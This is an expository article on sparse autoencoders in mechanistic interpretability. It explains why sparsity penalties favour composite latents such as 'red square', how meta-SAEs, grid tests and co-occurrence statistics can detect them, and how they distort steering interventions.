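# How composite latents distort steering, circuit analysis and feature enumeration

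## What is a composite latent, and why would a dictionary contain one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can name. Each part is called a latent, and together the latents form the SAE's dictionary. A composite latent represents several independent properties at once. For example, a dictionary might contain a single latent for "red square" rather than one for "red" and another for "square". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow, and much of the early work with them started from the hope that each latent would match one basic concept.

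### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, called the activation. The entries of this vector, called neurons, often can't be interpreted one at a time. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

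Researchers have had more luck with directions, meaning fixed combinations of all the entries. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each v is a vector of length 1 that belongs to one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept. Most strengths are zero on any given token. As long as the directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of x with any v is roughly the matching a. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. This whole picture is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it, and Wattenberg and Viégas themselves suspect that a plain sum is too simple.

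An SAE tries to recover the directions from a large sample of activations and nothing else. Its encoder computes

f = σ(Ex + e)

where E is a matrix, e a vector of offsets, and σ a function that sets negative (in some versions also small) values to zero. The vector f has one entry per latent, and a latent fires, or is active, when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

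x̂ = Df + d

so that every firing latent adds its own column of D, its decoder direction, multiplied by the strength of its firing. The average number of latents active on an input is called L0. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form of the training loss, which leaving aside an auxiliary term in some designs is

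‖x − x̂‖² + λ·P(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets how heavily.

SAE designs differ mostly in how they impose that second pressure. The original design sets P to the L1 norm, the sum of all firing strengths, because a plain count of active latents provides no gradient for training. An SAE can reduce an L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction by using longer decoder directions and weaker firings, so Bricken and colleagues fixed every decoder direction at length 1. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input. BatchTopK SAEs apply the same quota across a batch, so k becomes the average number of latents per input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent and penalise L0 directly.

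All of these reward a description that uses few latents, but none contains a term for whether the latents match the concepts the network works with. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) states that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the underlying model, and that sparsity is a proxy for interpretability.

### Two dictionaries for red squares

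Thorpe used coloured shapes in 1989 to compare ways neurons might code a stimulus. Olah (2023) borrowed the example in *Distributed Representations*, and Leask and colleagues use it for SAEs. The smallest version has two colours and two shapes.

Let *r* and *b* be the directions for red and blue, and *s* and *c* the directions for square and circle. All four have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, so only four activations exist: *r* + *s*, *r* + *c*, *b* + *s* and *b* + *c*. They occur equally often, so an object's colour gives no information about its shape. For simplicity, the decoder offset d is zero.

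A factored dictionary has one latent for each colour and one for each shape. The encoder for the "red" latent takes the inner product of *r* with the activation. This product is 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one. A red square makes the "red" and "square" latents fire, and the decoder adds *r* and *s* together.

The composite dictionary also has four latents, one for each combination. Its "red square" latent has the decoder direction (*r* + *s*)/√2, where dividing by √2 makes the length 1, so it has to fire at √2 to rebuild *r* + *s*. It must also not fire on red circles, although they share the component *r*. The encoder can do this by taking the inner product of the activation with √2(*r* + *s*) and subtracting an offset of √2. A red square then gives 2√2 − √2 = √2. Red circles and blue squares give √2 − √2 = 0, and a blue circle gives −√2, which σ turns into 0.

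| | Factored dictionary | Composite dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | *r*, *b*, *s*, *c* | (*r*+*s*)/√2, (*r*+*c*)/√2, (*b*+*s*)/√2, (*b*+*c*)/√2 |
| Firing on a red square | "red" at 1, "square" at 1 | "red square" at √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of firing strengths (L1) | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

### Why the sparsity penalty favours composites

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four activations exactly, so the penalty determines which has the lower loss. An L1 penalty is 2λ per input for the factored dictionary and 1.41λ for the composite one, about 29% less. This is because one step along *r* and one along *s* add up to a length of 2, while the diagonal has length √2 by Pythagoras' theorem. (An L1 penalty also pulls all firing strengths a little below the values in the table, but the ranking stays the same.) An L0 penalty is half as large for the composite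 dictionary. In a TopK SAE with k = 1, the factored dictionary can keep only the colour or the shape of a red square, which loses half of the activation's squared length, while the composite dictionary loses nothing.

Colour and shape are independent in the example, and the loss still ranks the factored dictionary lower, so correlation plays no part in this. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about products of independent attributes. The problem would be different if every red thing were square and every square thing red. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

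A wider dictionary has more room for composite latents. The example with two colours and two shapes doesn't show this, because both dictionaries need four latents. With three of each, the case that Leask and colleagues draw, the factored dictionary needs six latents and the composite one nine. A small SAE may not have room for nine, but a larger one does. Consistent with this, Bussmann and colleagues describe composition, along with related distortions, as getting worse as dictionaries grow. One reader of a post by Till (2024), *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that an SAE with unlimited width could reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity at once, but would lose everything one wanted to know about the structure of the data.

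Till himself looked at the opposite situation, where latents are scarce. Suppose three latents are available for three concepts, two of them common and one rare. Training can settle on one latent per concept, or it can drop the rare concept and use the freed latent for the two common ones in combination. In the units of the example, with λ = 0.1, the combination latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the common concepts coincide, and the missing latent raises it by about 0.9 each time the rare concept occurs. The swap therefore lowers the overall loss once the common pair occurs more than about fifteen times as often as the rare concept. With a heavier sparsity penalty, that ratio is smaller. Till considers a lighter penalty a poor solution because sparsity is what made the latents readable.

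The incentive weakens or vanishes under some conditions. With k = 2, a TopK SAE reaches zero error with either dictionary of the example. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low or too high, and that L0 is too low in most commonly used SAEs. A combination latent also gains little when two attributes rarely occur together, or when their strengths vary separately and one fixed direction cannot reconstruct every mixture. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), a four-latent SAE perfectly recovered four features that fired independently and mostly alone.

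Another reader of Till's post trained a toy model, built to provoke the problem, in which the SAE learned none of the individual features. The reader offered it as proof that composites can happen, which is weaker than proof that they do happen in a large model.

### Latents that resemble composites

A polysemantic latent fires for any one of several unrelated things. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, found one for the word "too" that covered both "too hot" and "me too". A composite latent fires only when its component concepts occur together, so a "red square" latent needs both red and square. Composites are harder to notice because someone who looks through the inputs that activate this latent will see only red squares and correctly label it "red square". Such a latent is monosemantic (it responds to one coherent concept) without being atomic (indivisible into simpler ones). Levinson groups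 both kinds under "non-atomic", along with a latent for Albert Einstein that Leask and colleagues broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", using a second SAE trained on decoder directions.

Feature splitting divides a category into its subtypes. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, and a larger one may replace it with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The "comma" latent also writes "punctuation mark" into the activation, so it carries more than one idea, as a composite does. But every comma is a punctuation mark, whereas a composite such as "red square" combines attributes that often occur apart.

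Composition is easy to mistake for splitting. Anyone who follows only the "red" latent from a small dictionary to a large one will see it replaced by "red square" and "red circle", which looks like a split. The "red square" direction, (*r* + *s*)/√2, is recognizable as a composite because it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both *r* and *s*. Leask and colleagues found latents in larger SAEs that closely resembled several latents of a smaller one.

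Researchers don't yet know how much of what they call splitting is composition. Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. They found even finer variants in wider dictionaries, and suggested that the network's own features might be finer still. Till interprets the same latents as products of a feature for the word "the" and features for the subject of the text. His interpretation fits the arithmetic above, but he only proposes tests for it and does not run them.

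In absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. If a fifth latent, "red square", is added to the factored dictionary, the loss falls when "red" and "square" stop firing on red squares, because one latent fires instead of two. The "red" latent then fires for every red object except squares. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once "Lily" has its own latent. *A is for Absorption* attributes these gaps to the same sparsity penalty. A dictionary can therefore have both faults in the same place, as it does here, where the "red square" latent is composite and the "red" latent shows absorption.

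The hardest case to tell apart is a conjunction that the model itself computes and uses. Olah describes a code with one neuron for every pair of colour and shape. With this code, a later neuron that adds up its inputs can fire for black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. If colour and shape instead have separate directions, the later neuron's response is a colour part plus a shape part. Its responses to the first two objects must then have the same total as its responses to the other two, so it cannot be high on one pair and low on the other. A network that has to make this distinction must compute the conjunction, and a latent for that conjunction describes the network correctly.

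The model might also add a direction *q* only for red squares, making their activation *r* + *s* + *q*. A latent for *q* alone would be as basic as one for *r*. The penalty would still favour a single latent for all three, because it would fire at a strength of √3, while three separate latents would fire at a total strength of 3. Finding a "red square" latent therefore doesn't show whether the model has a separate red-square concept, and activations alone may not show it either. The Einstein latent is ambiguous in the same way. Levinson allows that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry, and a language model that answers questions about him plausibly represents him as more than the sum of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

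Researchers use latents in three main ways. In steering, they change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation or by fixing the latent at a chosen value. In circuit analysis, they graph how latents cause one another to fire and together produce an output. In enumeration, they treat the dictionary as a list of the concepts a model represents.

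## How can one tell that a latent in a real model is composite?

In the example with coloured shapes, the directions for red, blue, square and circle are known, so anyone can check whether a latent mixes two of them. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a latent with a coherent label can still be composite. Researchers have to look for indirect signs in the decoder directions, the inputs on which a latent fires, and how often latents fire together.

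### Shared components in the decoder

Two composites that share an attribute point partly in the same direction. For "red square" and "red circle", the inner product of the decoder directions is

½(*r* + *s*)·(*r* + *c*) = ½(*r*·*r* + *r*·*c* + *s*·*r* + *s*·*c*) = ½

because *r*·*r* is 1 and the other three products are zero. Both directions have length 1, so their cosine similarity is also 0.5. "Red square" and "blue circle" have nothing in common and a cosine similarity of 0, as do any two latents of the factored dictionary.

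Bussmann and colleagues use this to score whole dictionaries. They find each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, then average these maxima. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the average was considerably lower for the nested "Matryoshka" SAEs they propose than for standard designs. They interpret a high average as a sign of composition, as do Martin-Linares and Ling.

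Other structures can also produce a similarity of 0.5. For example, a "comma" latent and a "question mark" latent might each write a shared punctuation component plus one of their own. In a toy model that Bussmann and colleagues built to provoke absorption, a standard SAE learned general latents that were highly similar to their more specific relatives, even though no independent attributes were involved. A high similarity therefore shows that latents overlap but doesn't establish the cause.

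The pattern of similarities is more informative than the average. With three colours and three shapes, "red square" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the other two red shapes and the other two squares, and 0 with the remaining four composites. The latents for "red circle" and "blue square" are both similar to "red square" but not to each other, whereas latents for subtypes of punctuation are all equally similar to one another.

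No fixed similarity threshold will pick out composites in real decoders, because the similarity between latents that share a component depends on the components' relative lengths and on the decoder offset. If the colour component is twice as long as the shape component, two red latents have a similarity of 0.8 and two square latents only 0.2. The example sets the decoder offset to zero, but a trained offset can supply the average activation, so that each latent only has to add the difference from it. This lowers the example's 0.5 to 0.44 with ten colours and ten shapes, and to 0 with two of each.

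### A second SAE trained on the first

Leask and colleagues search for shared components across a whole dictionary by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Its latents are called meta-latents. Given the nine composites of three colours and three shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents could learn the three colour directions and the three shape directions, and rebuild "red square" as 0.71*r* + 0.71*s*. The meta-SAE has to be much smaller than the dictionary it breaks down because otherwise, as Levinson points out, it could memorise the individual directions.

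The main experiment used an SAE with 49,152 latents that Leask and colleagues had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. Each latent's decoder direction was one training example for a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, and an average of four meta-latents were active per direction. Because 49,152 examples is a tiny training set for an SAE, the researchers passed over them 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

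Their main example is the latent for Albert Einstein. It broke down into six meta-latents:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

Electricity fits a physicist only loosely. The last item concerns the spelling of the name, but it may still be a real component. Bussmann and colleagues measure absorption on this kind of feature by checking whether a first-letter latent fails to activate on words that have their own latent. If the general "starts with E" latent does not activate on "Einstein", the Einstein latent has to add that information itself. This would be a case of absorption, though, and not of two independent attributes in one latent.

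Other decompositions are also mixed. The one for rugby contains sports activities and sports leagues, but also Ireland and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A Californian city isn't an attribute of an operating system, and presumably appears because the companies involved are based there.

Leask and colleagues used a quiz to check that the decompositions make sense in general. GPT-4o-mini first wrote an explanation of each latent, based on text that activates it, and of each meta-latent, based on what the latents containing it have in common. It was then given only the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and had to pick that latent's explanation out of five. On a random sample of 1,000 latents, it was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

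This is good evidence that the meta-latents carry meaning, but the quiz is fairly easy. The four wrong answers came from random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. Einstein is much easier to pick out from among rugby, commas and phone brands than from among other physicists. The quiz also has a small leak, because the explanation of a meta-latent draws on all the latents that contain it, including the one in question. A typical meta-latent belongs to about 85 latents, so the leak matters mainly for meta-latents that belong to only a few. And a latent for a subtype, such as "comma", could pass the quiz as easily as a composite.

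If the decoder directions shared no structure, a meta-SAE of this size could still copy 2,304 of them and explain about 5% of the variance. The actual figure of 55% is far higher, so the latents clearly do share components. However, *r* alone accounts for half of the squared length of the "red square" direction in the worked example, and four meta-latents per latent explained only slightly more than that in GPT-2 small. The 55% is also an average, so it doesn't show how well any individual latent breaks down. It would be the same if about half of the latents broke down perfectly and the rest not at all.

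The meta-latents leave nearly half of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained part may well contain what matters most about a latent. For example, Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so apart from the letter E, most of what distinguishes Einstein from Planck must be in that part.

Leask and colleagues also checked whether the meta-latents correspond to anything outside the meta-SAE. Many closely resembled latents from an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. These results agree with their stitching experiments, in which they moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes, and make it unlikely that the meta-latents are an artefact of the second round of training.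 The meta-latents could still be composite themselves, because a smaller SAE can also contain composites.

A more serious limitation is that a meta-SAE receives only decoder directions, while the encoder determines when a latent fires. Without its offset of √2, the encoder of the "red square" latent would give 2√2 for a red square, √2 for a red circle or a blue square, and 0 for a blue circle. The latent would then fire on anything red or square, which would make it polysemantic. Its decoder direction would be unchanged, so a meta-SAE would still break it down into "red" and "square".

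This confusion between "and" and "or" is a practical problem. Levinson trained SAEs with a penalty on decoder directions that a meta-SAE can easily reconstruct, and lists four latents from ordinary SAEs that split when the penalty was applied. In all four, a single word had several uses. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, one latent fired for cookies in recipes and for cookies in web browsers, without needing both in the same text.

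In a replication, Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on standard BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with up to 36,864 latents. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance for the BatchTopK dictionary and 42% for the Matryoshka one. This share rose with dictionary size for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka. The 55% matches the GPT-2 result, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because these meta-SAEs had a quarter as many entries as the dictionary, compared with about a twentieth in the original. A meta-SAE with a quarter as many entries could explain 25% of the variance just by copying latents, so the comparison between the two designs is more informative than either percentage.

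Levinson extends the method to GPT-2 large and Gemma 2 9B, but uses it as part of training, not to measure how far existing latents decompose. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and there appears to be no meta-SAE result for a model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Firing on every combination

A more direct test is to present every combination of attribute values and record when the latent fires. With three colours and three shapes, there are nine cells to fill in. Different kinds of latents would produce different patterns:

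| Latent | Fires on | Cells out of 9 | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red square" (composite) | red squares | 1 | *r* and *s* |
| "red" (single attribute) | all three red shapes | 3 | *r* |
| "red" with absorption | red circles and red triangles | 2 | *r* |
| "red or square" (polysemantic) | everything red and every square | 5 | *r* and *s* |

This test easily distinguishes a composite latent from a polysemantic one, which a meta-SAE cannot do. It needs at least three values per attribute. With only squares and circles, a "red" latent that has lost red squares to absorption fires only on red circles, just as a "red circle" composite does, and only the decoder direction would distinguish the two.

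The same table can help with the harder question of whether the model itself has a concept of a red square. Let *v* be the encoder's output before negative values become zero. If each activation is just a colour direction plus a shape direction, then *v* is a colour part plus a shape part plus a constant, and

*v*(red square) − *v*(red circle) − *v*(blue square) + *v*(blue circle) = 0.

The composite latent of the worked example gives √2 − 0 − 0 − √2 = 0, so its preference for red squares comes entirely from the cut-off at zero. If the model adds a further direction *q* for red squares only, and the encoder responds to *q*, the sum is no longer zero. Researchers can also add and subtract the model's four activations without using the SAE, which gives *q* directly. Any real network will produce small nonzero results, so only a large one would count as evidence of *q*, and it would still not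 show that later layers use *q*.

This full test appears to have been proposed but not yet run on SAE latents for ordinary attributes of text, such as topic, tense or language. Part of the difficulty is that the attributes have to be chosen first. Ten attributes with three values each make 59,049 cells. A meta-SAE could narrow the choice by suggesting candidates. For the Einstein latent, the test would then use texts about other famous German scientists, famous scientists from elsewhere, obscure German scientists and so on. If the latent did not activate on texts about Planck and Heisenberg, who belong in the same cell as Einstein, it would be a latent for one person and not for a combination of attributes, even if its decoder direction decomposes well.

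*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) comes close to a test for composite latents. It uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one annotated attribute. A latent that matches the attribute should fire more when the attribute appears and less when it disappears. Changing one attribute at a time matters because a latent may correlate with an attribute only by representing something else that tends to occur with it. But a single pair can miss a composite. If a blue square turns red, a "red square" latent fires, just as a "red" latent should. Exposing the composite requires a pair in which some other shape, such as a circle, turns red, because the "red square" latent would not fire.

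*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) tests a complete grid of stimuli, though on a transformer trained on recordings of neural activity, not a language model. The stimuli were moving stripes in eight orientations and at several temporal frequencies, and the study measures the fraction of combinations in which each latent is strongly active. SAE latents were more selective than the baseline, which the study counts in favour of the SAE. But selectivity alone can't be the criterion, because in the table above a composite fires in one cell out of nine and would score better than a "red" latent, which fires in three.

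The clearest language-model example of a unit that responds to a pair comes from arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, traces computations with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the input-output behaviour of part of a network. According to a review of the paper, some of the units found for sums such as 36 + 59 in Anthropic's Claude Haiku detect a property of the input numbers, and others act as a lookup table for a pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9.

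Firing in a single cell of a grid of final digits can make a unit look like a composite, but it doesn't prove that the dictionary has merged features the model represents separately. A unit for 6 and 9, for example, could reflect a combination that the model computes because it is useful for addition. Both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 end in 5, while 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 don't. As with Olah's black circles and white triangles, separate contributions from the two digits can't single out the first two sums.

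### Which latents fire together

Co-occurrence statistics need neither annotations nor specially written inputs, only a large amount of ordinary text. The phi coefficient measures whether two latents fire together more often than chance would predict. If the latents fire on N₁ and N₂ out of n tokens, and on N₁₂ tokens together, then

φ = (N₁₂·n − N₁·N₂) / √(N₁(n − N₁)·N₂(n − N₂)).

φ is 0 for latents that fire independently, 1 for latents that always fire together, and −1 if every token activates exactly one of the two. Levinson uses the average absolute value of φ over all pairs as the main measure of how atomic a dictionary is. Levinson expects latents with blended content to have many small correlations, which separating the content should reduce.

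The worked example gives a reason to be careful with this measure. In the factored dictionary with two colours and two shapes, "red" and "blue" have φ = −1, as do "square" and "circle", and the other four pairs have φ = 0, so the mean absolute φ is 1/3. In the composite dictionary, each latent fires on a quarter of inputs and no two fire together, so all six pairs have φ = −1/3 and the mean absolute φ is also 1/3. With three colours and three shapes, the mean is 0.2 for the factored dictionary and 0.125 for the composite one, so the composite dictionary would count as more atomic.

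Real dictionaries are much larger and their latents fire far less often. Levinson measured φ for about 209 million pairs of latents from an SAE on GPT-2 large and found an average size of 0.00227. Four other SAEs without the penalty averaged 0.00215, about 5% less, so small differences between dictionaries deserve some suspicion. Around 76% of pairs had a negative φ, and even the most strongly associated pairs reached only about 0.13. Levinson also has a language model check how well descriptions of the latents fit their activations, though a composite can pass that check too.

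A high φ can also reflect only a shared topic. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) groups SAE latents by how often they occur together and finds, among other clusters, one for code and mathematics. Of the five co-occurrence measures it compares, φ best predicts which latents have similar decoder directions. Co-occurrence and geometry are therefore not independent evidence, so agreement between them adds less than it would if they were.

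How often concepts occur together can still help identify latents that may be composite. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses TopK SAEs that may use fewer latents than the data has concepts. In that setting, a latent that writes two concepts at once is the best solution when the two occur together often enough to outweigh the separate occurrences of the concepts it would displace. Frequent pairs are therefore worth checking. Rare or uncorrelated pairs can't be ruled out, because a sparsity penalty can also favour composites of independent attributes.

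Comparing latents from two different dictionaries is more promising than comparing latents within one. Levinson does this to find latents that overlap strongly with several latents of another SAE. Suppose a smaller SAE for the same layer has separate "red" and "square" latents. In the two-by-two example, the "red square" composite has φ = 0.58 with each of them. The polysemantic "red or square" latent has the same φ with each, so φ can't distinguish it from the composite, but the underlying counts can. "Red" fires whenever the composite does, and also fires without it half the time. The polysemantic latent fires whenever "red" does, but "red" fires only two thirds of the time that the polysemantic latent does.

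## What does steering with a composite latent change?

Steering is the easiest of the three uses to analyse, because the intervention is an addition of vectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, write it as

x′ = x + α·v

where x is the activation, v is the latent's decoder direction at length 1, and α is the strength. They add the same vector at every token, both in the prompt and in the model's answer. Fixing the latent at a chosen value t amounts to adding (t − f)·v, where f is the strength at which it already fires. Choosing t = 0 ablates the latent.

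### Adding "red square" to a blue circle

Suppose someone wants to make a blue circle red, has only the composite dictionary, and picks the "red square" latent. Adding its decoder direction at the usual strength of √2 gives

(*b* + *c*) + √2·(*r* + *s*)/√2 = *b* + *c* + *r* + *s*.

The activation now contains one unit of each colour and one unit of each shape. Steering with the "red" latent of the factored dictionary would have given *b* + *c* + *r*, which also leaves the blue in place. The only problem specific to the composite latent is therefore the conflict between square and circle.

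Increasing the steering strength doesn't make the composite change colour alone. At strength α, the composite adds α/√2 of red and α/√2 of square. If later layers use the strongest colour and the strongest shape, both switch as soon as α exceeds √2, so the blue circle turns into a red square without ever being a red circle.

The result also depends on the starting object:

| Starting activation | After adding √2 × "red square" | After adding 1 × "red" |
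|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2*r* + 2*s* | 2*r* + *s* |
| Red circle | 2*r* + *s* + *c* | 2*r* + *c* |
| Blue square | *r* + *b* + 2*s* | *r* + *b* + *s* |
| Blue circle | *r* + *b* + *s* + *c* | *r* + *b* + *c* |

The steered blue circle is unlike any activation in the SAE's training data. If a researcher runs it back through the encoder to check the edit, all four composite latents have an inner product of 2√2 with it, so each fires at √2 after subtracting the offset of √2. "Red circle" and "blue square" are then active even though the researcher didn't steer with them. The decoder sums all four contributions and returns an activation twice as long as the one given to the encoder.

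The arithmetic is different if the two colours have opposite directions, but steering still changes colour and shape together. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained a small model to store two pairs of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions. The model gave the two features in each pair opposite directions. With this arrangement, blue is −*r* and circle is −*s*, so adding *r* + *s* to a blue circle gives zero, and adding it twice gives a red square.

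Steering tests don't always check for this kind of error. *D-Scope* (2026), which steers image generators with SAEs, uses a benchmark of 1,000 cases with attributes such as colour and material. Some prompts leave the attribute open and others name a competing one. If a prompt asked for a circle of no stated colour, the "red square" latent would have no other colour to override, but its square would still conflict with the circle. *D-Scope* scores how well the target region matches the request and how much the rest of the picture changes. A circle that became square as it turned red could do well on both scores.

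Steering by adding a latent's decoder direction bypasses the encoder, so a composite "red and square" latent and a polysemantic "red or square" latent with the same direction would have the same effect on a blue circle. Levinson warns that steering with a latent that conflates two concepts will produce the desired behaviour but also affect unrelated contexts. City latents can cause a similar problem. For example, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* reports that replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris one in GPT-2 small changed country, language, continent and currency together.

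### Suppressing "red square"

Suppose the aim is to remove red from the activation for a red square. Setting the "red square" latent to zero removes *r* + *s*, the whole activation, so the shape disappears along with the colour. If a trained decoder offset supplies the average activation, that average remains, but it contains equal amounts of both colours and both shapes, so the information about shape is still lost.

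On a red circle, the latent isn't firing, so setting it to zero leaves *r* + *c* unchanged. The same intervention therefore also removes too little. With ten equally common shapes, it would miss 90% of red objects.

A researcher could instead subtract *r* + *s* from every activation, or project the direction out by subtracting each activation's component along it. Neither method requires the latent to fire.

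| Activation | Latent set to zero | *r* + *s* subtracted everywhere | Direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | *r* + *c* | *c* − *s* | ½*r* + *c* − ½*s* |
| Blue square | *b* + *s* | *b* − *r* | *b* + ½*s* − ½*r* |
| Blue circle | *b* + *c* | *b* + *c* − *r* − *s* | *b* + *c* |

Subtracting everywhere removes red from red circles, but it also removes the shape of blue squares. Projection removes only half the red from a red circle, and it also removes half the squareness of a blue square.

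Setting both the "red square" and "red circle" latents to zero, instead of just one, removes the color from all red objects, but it also erases their shapes.

### Subtracting one composite from another

The composite dictionary does contain enough information to change colour alone. Subtracting "blue square" from "red square" gives

(*r* + *s*)/√2 − (*b* + *s*)/√2 = (*r* − *b*)/√2.

The square component cancels, so adding √2 times this difference to a blue circle gives *r* + *c*, which is exactly a red circle, even though neither latent represents circles. This works better than adding the factored "red" latent alone, because it also removes the blue component.

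The vector is a contrast between two colours, so it works only on objects that have one of them. Adding it to a green circle would produce conflicting red and green components and a negative amount of blue. Subtracting it from a red object makes the object blue, even though the user may have wanted only to remove red.

Both composites have to exist, and someone has to recognise them as a matching pair. Steering with "red square" minus "blue circle" would change both colour and shape. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes the same mistake with pairs of prompts. If the prompts for age contrast a young woman with an old man, the resulting vector changes both age and gender.

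The component they share must also be equally large in both. Suppose red has length 2 in the model's activations and every other feature has length 1. At unit length, "red square" is (2*r* + *s*)/√5 and "blue square" is (*b* + *s*)/√2, so subtracting the second from the first leaves a square component of −0.26*s*. Multiplying each direction by its usual firing strength before subtracting, √5 for the first and √2 for the second, cancels *s* and gives 2*r* − *b*.

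If the model has its own red-square concept *q*, the difference becomes *r* − *b* + *q*. Steering a blue circle with this difference would add a red-square concept to a circle.

### Averaging over shapes

Averaging the red composites gives an approximation to red itself. With *n* shapes *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average of their decoder directions is

(1/√2)·(*r* + (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*).

Each shape keeps a component 1/*n* as large as the red one. The shape components are perpendicular, so their combined length is √(*n*·1/*n*²) = 1/√*n* times that of the red component. This ratio is 0.5 for four shapes and 0.25 for sixteen.

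The residue can do less harm than its length suggests. With four shapes, adding √2 times the average to a blue circle raises circle to 1.25 and the other three shapes to 0.25 each, so circle still leads by 1. But if the dictionary has no "red circle" latent, steering with the average of the other three latents adds 0.33 to every shape except circle, and circle's lead falls to 0.67.

Steering with the average of the red composites leaves the blue in place. Subtracting the average of the blue composites from that average removes the blue, and also cancels the residue if both averages cover the same shapes. In the example, this works no better than using one matching pair. In a real decoder, each direction has its own deviations, and averaging several pairs should reduce them.

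A real dictionary may not contain a complete set of composite latents. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for a latent while "inspiring architecture" is too rare. Dictionaries can also mix composite and individual latents. In one experiment by Anders and colleagues, four of five SAEs learned none of the individual features and the fifth learned one. When 75% of inputs contained only one feature, SAEs found individual features more often, but not reliably.

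Common selection methods don't necessarily find the whole set either. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a method that compares each latent's average activation on texts with and without the target property. Suppose 90% of the red examples are squares. "Red square" then averages 1.27 on the red examples and "red circle" only 0.14, so steering with only the top latent adds squares along with red. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that keeping only the highest-scoring latents is suboptimal for steering. It suggests also including split latents, which it looks for among latents whose directions are similar to that of a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations). In this example, that could add "red circle" back to the set.

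Both repairs give clean results in the activation, but their effects on the model's behaviour may not add and subtract in the same way. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Including interactions between pairs of directions made predictions of how the combinations would affect the model's answers to benchmark questions much better, raising the score for ranking the combinations correctly from 0.59 to 0.78. Because of such interactions, a subtraction that cancels exactly in the activation could fail to cancel in the model's behaviour.

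### Why the label may hide the problem

Anyone who knows that a latent means "red square" can expect steering with it to affect shape as well as color. But a language model that labels latents from activating examples, as in a method *Qwen-Scope* describes, may name only the more noticeable attribute. It could label a latent for angry French text "anger", for example.

If attributes vary in strength, the strongest examples can be misleading. For a circle with 3 units of red, the encoder of the "red square" latent gives 3√2 − √2 = 2.83, twice the value for an ordinary red square. Vividly red circles would therefore rank above ordinary red squares in a list of top examples. "Red" would be a reasonable label for that list, but the decoder would still add a square.

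Checking the latent's label by steering can also miss the second attribute. Suppose a blue circle has 0.5 units of blue and 2 units of circle. Red overtakes blue at a steering strength of 0.71, but square doesn't overtake circle until 2.83. Between those strengths, steering turns the object red but leaves it a circle, which seems to confirm the label "red".

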